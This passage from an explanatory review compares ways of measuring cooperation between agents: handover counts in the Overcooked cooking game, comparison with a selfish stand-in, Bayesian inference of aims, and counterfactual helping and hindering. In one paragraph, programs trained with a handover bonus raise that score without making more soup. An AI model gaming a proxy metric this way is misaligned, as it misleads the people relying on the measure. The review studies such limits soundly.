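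They applied the measure to Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to test how well programs work with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks, who share the reward, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. In one kitchen, neither cook can finish a soup without the other. In the other kitchen, a cook can do everything alone, but handing onions across the middle counter is more efficient.

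Biswas and colleagues tested programs trained with four existing methods, COLE, HSP, MEP and FCP. Each method trains a program mainly to earn the shared reward, using a varied population of simulated partners. The next table shows the results when each program worked with a copy of itself.

| Program | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers, optional | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive handovers, required |
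|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.2 | 200 | 30.4 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.8 | 100 | 22.9 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.1 | 140 | 29.5 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, COLE and HSP earned the same reward, but the COLE cooks made more than five times as many constructive handovers. Comparing only their rewards would have missed this difference.

The researchers also recruited 36 students to play with the programs, five of them in a pilot. Reward and constructive handovers were strongly correlated where cooperation was required (0.81) and only weakly correlated where it was optional (0.19). A strong correlation would be expected in a kitchen where no soup can be made without handovers. In the optional kitchen, for example, MEP earned more than twice as much as FCP with human partners (50 compared with 23), although both made about one constructive handover per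 game.

Biswas and colleagues counted attempts as well. If a person puts an onion on the counter and the program never uses it, the person has offered an opening that the program ignored. In the optional kitchen, the programs ignored between 70% and 98% of people's openings. In the other kitchen they ignored about 40%. When the partner was a script that kept putting onions on the counter for the program to use, HSP and FCP never took one, and those teams earned nothing at all. (The paper isn't entirely consistent about how MEP did with the script, giving 0.83 constructive handovers in a table and 1.83 in the text.)

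This is good evidence that a high shared reward can hide a program's failure to adapt to its partner, which matters to a person who has to work around it. But a pair can cooperate with few handovers. Two cooks might agree to tend one pot each and stay out of each other's way. They would make no handovers, so under the formula they would get the same score as two cooks who ignore each other. Biswas and colleagues say that they target only dependencies in which one action feeds into another, and leave other kinds for future work.

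Cooks can also hand things over by accident. A cook who needs free hands to fetch a dish might drop an onion on the nearest counter without thinking of her partner. If he picks it up and it ends up in a soup, the formula counts this as a constructive handover. It would also count a handover from West and colleagues' elephant to the beetle, as long as the beetle's next meal is one of the goals, because the elephant's dung supplies what that meal requires.

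In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added the number of constructive handovers to the training reward, with a weight of 0.3. Programs trained this way with the FCP, MEP and HSP methods made more and more handovers, while their task reward stayed about the same. The researchers reasonably present this as a way to encourage teamwork without sacrificing performance, but it also suggests a limit on the measure. The programs learned to hand over onions because they were now rewarded for it, and the extra handovers produced no noticeable extra soup. A high score is much weaker evidence of teamwork when the program was trained to raise that score.

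### Comparing the result with a selfish stand-in

Barnett and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with what a selfish agent would have done instead, a comparison that none of these formulas includes. They take the other agents' behaviour as given, which turns a game with many players into a decision problem for one. This problem is much easier to solve, and its solution is what a selfish agent would do in that position. The researcher chooses how far ahead and how widely to look for effects. Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to a range of behaviours in social dilemmas and predator-prey environments.

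A simple score in this spirit is enough to show how the comparison works, though it is only an illustration and not Barnett and colleagues' own formula:

score = total payoff from what the agent did − total payoff from the selfish choice

In the harmony game, the selfish choice is C, so a player who chooses C scores zero. The score therefore excludes harmony without anyone having to examine the player's motives. It also excludes the runners, since a selfish person would run too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who chooses C against a partner who also chooses C scores 1, because the total is 6 instead of the 5 a selfish player would produce.

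The score has a problem when a selfish agent has no single best choice. In the following made-up example, an agent chooses between three options, and A and B are equally good for the agent itself.

| Option | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Total | Score if A is the selfish choice | Score if B is the selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

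The selfish stand-in's choice determines whether option C scores 5 or 2, whether B is cooperative or neutral, and whether A is neutral or harmful. A researcher can settle this with an assumption, for instance that a selfish agent is indifferent, and average the two scores to give C 3.5. That doesn't help with near ties. If A gives the agent 5.01, A is the only selfish choice and C scores almost 5, but if A gives 4.99, the only selfish choice is B and C scores 2. In a simulation with estimated payoffs, an error of that size could easily decide the result.

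The choice of horizon matters at least as much. A selfish player who looks ahead plays C against a tit-for-tat partner who will probably be around for many more rounds. If the researcher's horizon covers only the current round, the stand-in plays D, and a player who chooses C gets credit for cooperating. If the horizon covers the whole relationship, the stand-in also plays C, and the player gets no credit. This dependence on the horizon seems more like a virtue than a flaw, because the researcher has to say which kind of selfishness the agent is supposed to have overcome. But two researchers who choose different horizons can honestly report different amounts of cooperation in the same game.

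The aggregate can also produce odd results. If the payoff for exploiting a partner in the prisoner's dilemma rises to 7, exploitation gives the higher total, so a player who refuses to exploit its partner would score −1. The same player would score 3 if only the partner's payoff counted. Anyone using such a measure therefore has to decide whose gains count, as with group welfare.

The comparison fails most clearly when a player blunders. In the public-goods game with four players, a selfish player contributes nothing. Someone who misunderstands the rules and puts in 10 units loses 6, while the others gain 12 between them. The total rises by 6, so the confused player scores 6, the same as a kind player who gave that amount on purpose. The score measures how much better the group does than it would under selfish play, and either incompetence or generosity can raise it.

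Pricing programs could be credited with cooperation in the same way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that nearly every program could have earned more with a better plan against its actual rival. If that plan would have taken profit from the rival, as seems likely, a program that failed to find it left its rival better off than a selfish seller would have. If the total is the two sellers' joint profit, many such programs would probably score as cooperative because they hadn't learned to pursue their own profit effectively.

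### Working back from choices to aims

To exclude blunders, a measure has to take account of what the agent was trying to do. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can sometimes work out which aims would make the agent's choices sensible.

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, describe two ways of planning. In the cooperative mode, a player imagines a single "group agent" that controls both players and maximises

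U_G = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' payoffs and w is the weight on the first. The player then does its own part of the best joint plan and expects its partner to do the rest, much as in the team reasoning that Pacherie borrows from Bacharach. In the competitive mode, each player maximises its own payoff, on the assumption that its partner is heading straight for its own goal.

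An observer starts with some belief about which mode a player is in and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(I | D) ∝ P(D | I) P(I)

I is the player's intention (the cooperative or competitive mode), and D is what the player did. An action is strong evidence for cooperation only if it is likely in the cooperative mode and unlikely in the competitive one.

Some situations are therefore far more informative than others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that if both players reach their goals in a coordination game, it could just be luck, whereas in a social dilemma only a cooperative intention is consistent with that result. Suppose cooperative players both reach their goals 90% of the time in either game, while competitive players do so 60% of the time in the coordination game and 5% of the time in the dilemma. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the players are cooperative would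 be only 60% confident after one success in the coordination game, but about 95% confident after one in the dilemma.

The researchers tested the model on people who played a simple video game in pairs. Each player moved a circle around a small grid, losing 1 point for every attempted move and earning 10 for reaching a goal of the right colour. The round ended as soon as anyone reached a goal, so both players could score only if they arrived on the same turn. About 50 pairs played each of four versions for 30 rounds. Two versions were coordination games and two were dilemmas, in which a player could gain by letting the partner down.

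The full model predicted how often each pair would succeed jointly, with correlations of 0.96 or 0.97 in all four versions. It was given each pair's earlier rounds, which must have helped. When the model had only one of its two modes, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 in the coordination games and from −0.09 to 0.45 in the dilemmas. A model that was wrong about what players might intend could therefore still predict the coordination games fairly well, so behaviour in those games revealed less about intentions than behaviour in the dilemmas.

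However, a player can use the cooperative mode without goodwill. In this model a higher-level planner chooses the mode and may use a rule like tit-for-tat. A selfish player who expects others to reciprocate could therefore plan cooperatively for as long as it benefits from doing so.

### Why one pattern of behaviour fits many aims

The problem is much harder once an observer considers more than two modes, because infinitely many aims can explain any pattern of behaviour. An agent that gets no reward from anything is indifferent between all its options, so any behaviour is consistent with that aim. An agent that values everything twice as much as another agent will make the same choices in every situation, including risky ones.

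Those cases are a nuisance, but unlike some others, they don't affect whether an agent cares about its partner more than about itself. If an agent values its own payoff plus w times its partner's, and the partner plays C in every game, we can check what the agent's moves in the first section's games imply about w. (This w differs slightly from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' weight because the agent's own payoff always counts in full.)

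| What the agent does | What follows about w |
|---|---|
| Plays C in the harmony game | Above −0.5 |
| Plays C in the prisoner's dilemma | Above 0.67 |
| Plays D when the payoff for exploitation rises to 7 | Below 1.33 |

In the harmony game, C gives the agent 1 more point and its partner 2 more points than D does. If w is the weight the agent puts on each of its partner's points relative to its own, it plays C when 1 + 2w is positive. Playing C is therefore consistent with an egoist, an altruist and even a mildly spiteful agent that counts each of its partner's points as a loss of 0.4. The other two situations narrow w to between 0.67 and 1.33, a range that includes an agent that weighs both players' points equally.

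That conclusion assumes the agent's aims have the form "own payoff plus w times partner's payoff". An agent that doesn't care about its partner at all, but gets 3 points' worth of satisfaction from playing C because it thinks C is the proper thing to do, would behave the same way in all three situations. In the prisoner's dilemma, C is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to it, which is more than 5 but less than 7.

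A fourth situation can separate the two. The agent's own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma stay at 3 for C and 5 for D, but the partner now gains 1 point from the agent's C instead of 3. An agent that cares about its partner with a weight below 1.33 will now play D, because 3 + 1.33 is less than 5. The agent that enjoys playing C will keep playing it, because nothing it values has changed. Each further situation can eliminate some of the remaining explanations if they predict different choices in it, so it helps to choose situations with particular rival explanations in mind.

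This method usually assumes that the agent chooses fairly sensibly. Most models allow for occasional slips, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds, but systematic misunderstandings don't. A player who keeps contributing to a public good in the mistaken belief that it will make them money looks like someone who values the others' gains, unless the observer's model allows for false beliefs. But allowing for them gives the observer even more ways to explain the same behaviour.

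### Trying to help and making a difference

Even a correct inference about someone's aims doesn't show whether anyone benefited. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg give the example of a young child who wants to help with the grocery shopping but slows the parent down.

They therefore measure the two separately. In their experiments, people watched a red figure try to reach a star in a limited time while a blue figure moved boxes out of its way or into it. One part of the model infers from blue's moves whether it meant to help or to hinder. The other removes blue, simulates many times what red would have done alone, and calculates how likely it is that the outcome would have been different. The researchers then combined the two parts to predict how responsible people would hold blue for what happened:

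responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × difference made

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with people's judgments, simple figures | Correlation, figures that reason about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |

In the first experiment, intention alone did nearly as well as the full model, but it did less well in the second, where blue might pretend to help. In one scenario, blue walked up to a box and grabbed it as if to clear the way, then left it there, so red had to turn back and ran out of time. People usually recognised the pretence, but only because they had watched to the end. An observer who stopped watching when blue reached the box would have recorded an attempt to help.

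In a third experiment, people didn't judge blue by the result alone. Blue sometimes tried to help, but red took a different route and failed anyway. On average, people rated blue's responsibility for these failures at about 30 out of 100, compared with 80 when blue had tried to hinder.

These studies examine how people judge others, and people can be wrong. The figures also make the problem easier than usual, because blue has no goal of its own in the grid and so no reason to move a box except to affect or impress red. If blue could also collect coins, it might move a box to reach one and clear red's path by accident. A model that includes only helping and hindering would probably classify this as help.

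Wu and colleagues ask what would have happened if blue hadn't been there, whereas Barnett and colleagues put a selfish agent in its place. The elephant makes a large difference to the dung beetle compared with no elephant, but none compared with a selfish elephant, which would produce just as much dung. Wu and colleagues' comparison is therefore suited to measuring how much a partner matters to the result, and Barnett and colleagues' to checking whether the partner did anything beyond looking after itself.

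### Four cases

Four cases show where the measures go wrong.

- Harmony: two selfish players always play C in the harmony game.
- Common cause: two strangers run to the same shelter whenever it rains.
- Blunder: two confused players in a public-goods game each pay in on a random half of the rounds.
- Failed joint effort: two cooks pass each other onions and dishes, but run out of time before they can serve any soup.

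If cooperation involves acting for a joint benefit, a measure should give "no" for the first three cases and "yes" for the last. The target for synergy is the number of people in the shelter in the second case and the group's total earnings in the others. The answers for the selfish comparison use the simple score above.

| Does the measure count it as cooperation? | Harmony | Common cause | Blunder | Failed joint effort |
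|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correlation times performance | No, because their moves never vary | Yes | No | No |
| Synergy | No, because their moves never vary | No | Yes | No |
| Constructive interdependence | No, though by-products such as dung would count | No | No | No, though it can record the attempts separately |
| Comparison with a selfish agent | No | No | Yes | No |
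| Inferred aims | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, unless the model allows for confusion | Yes, if a selfish cook would have acted differently |
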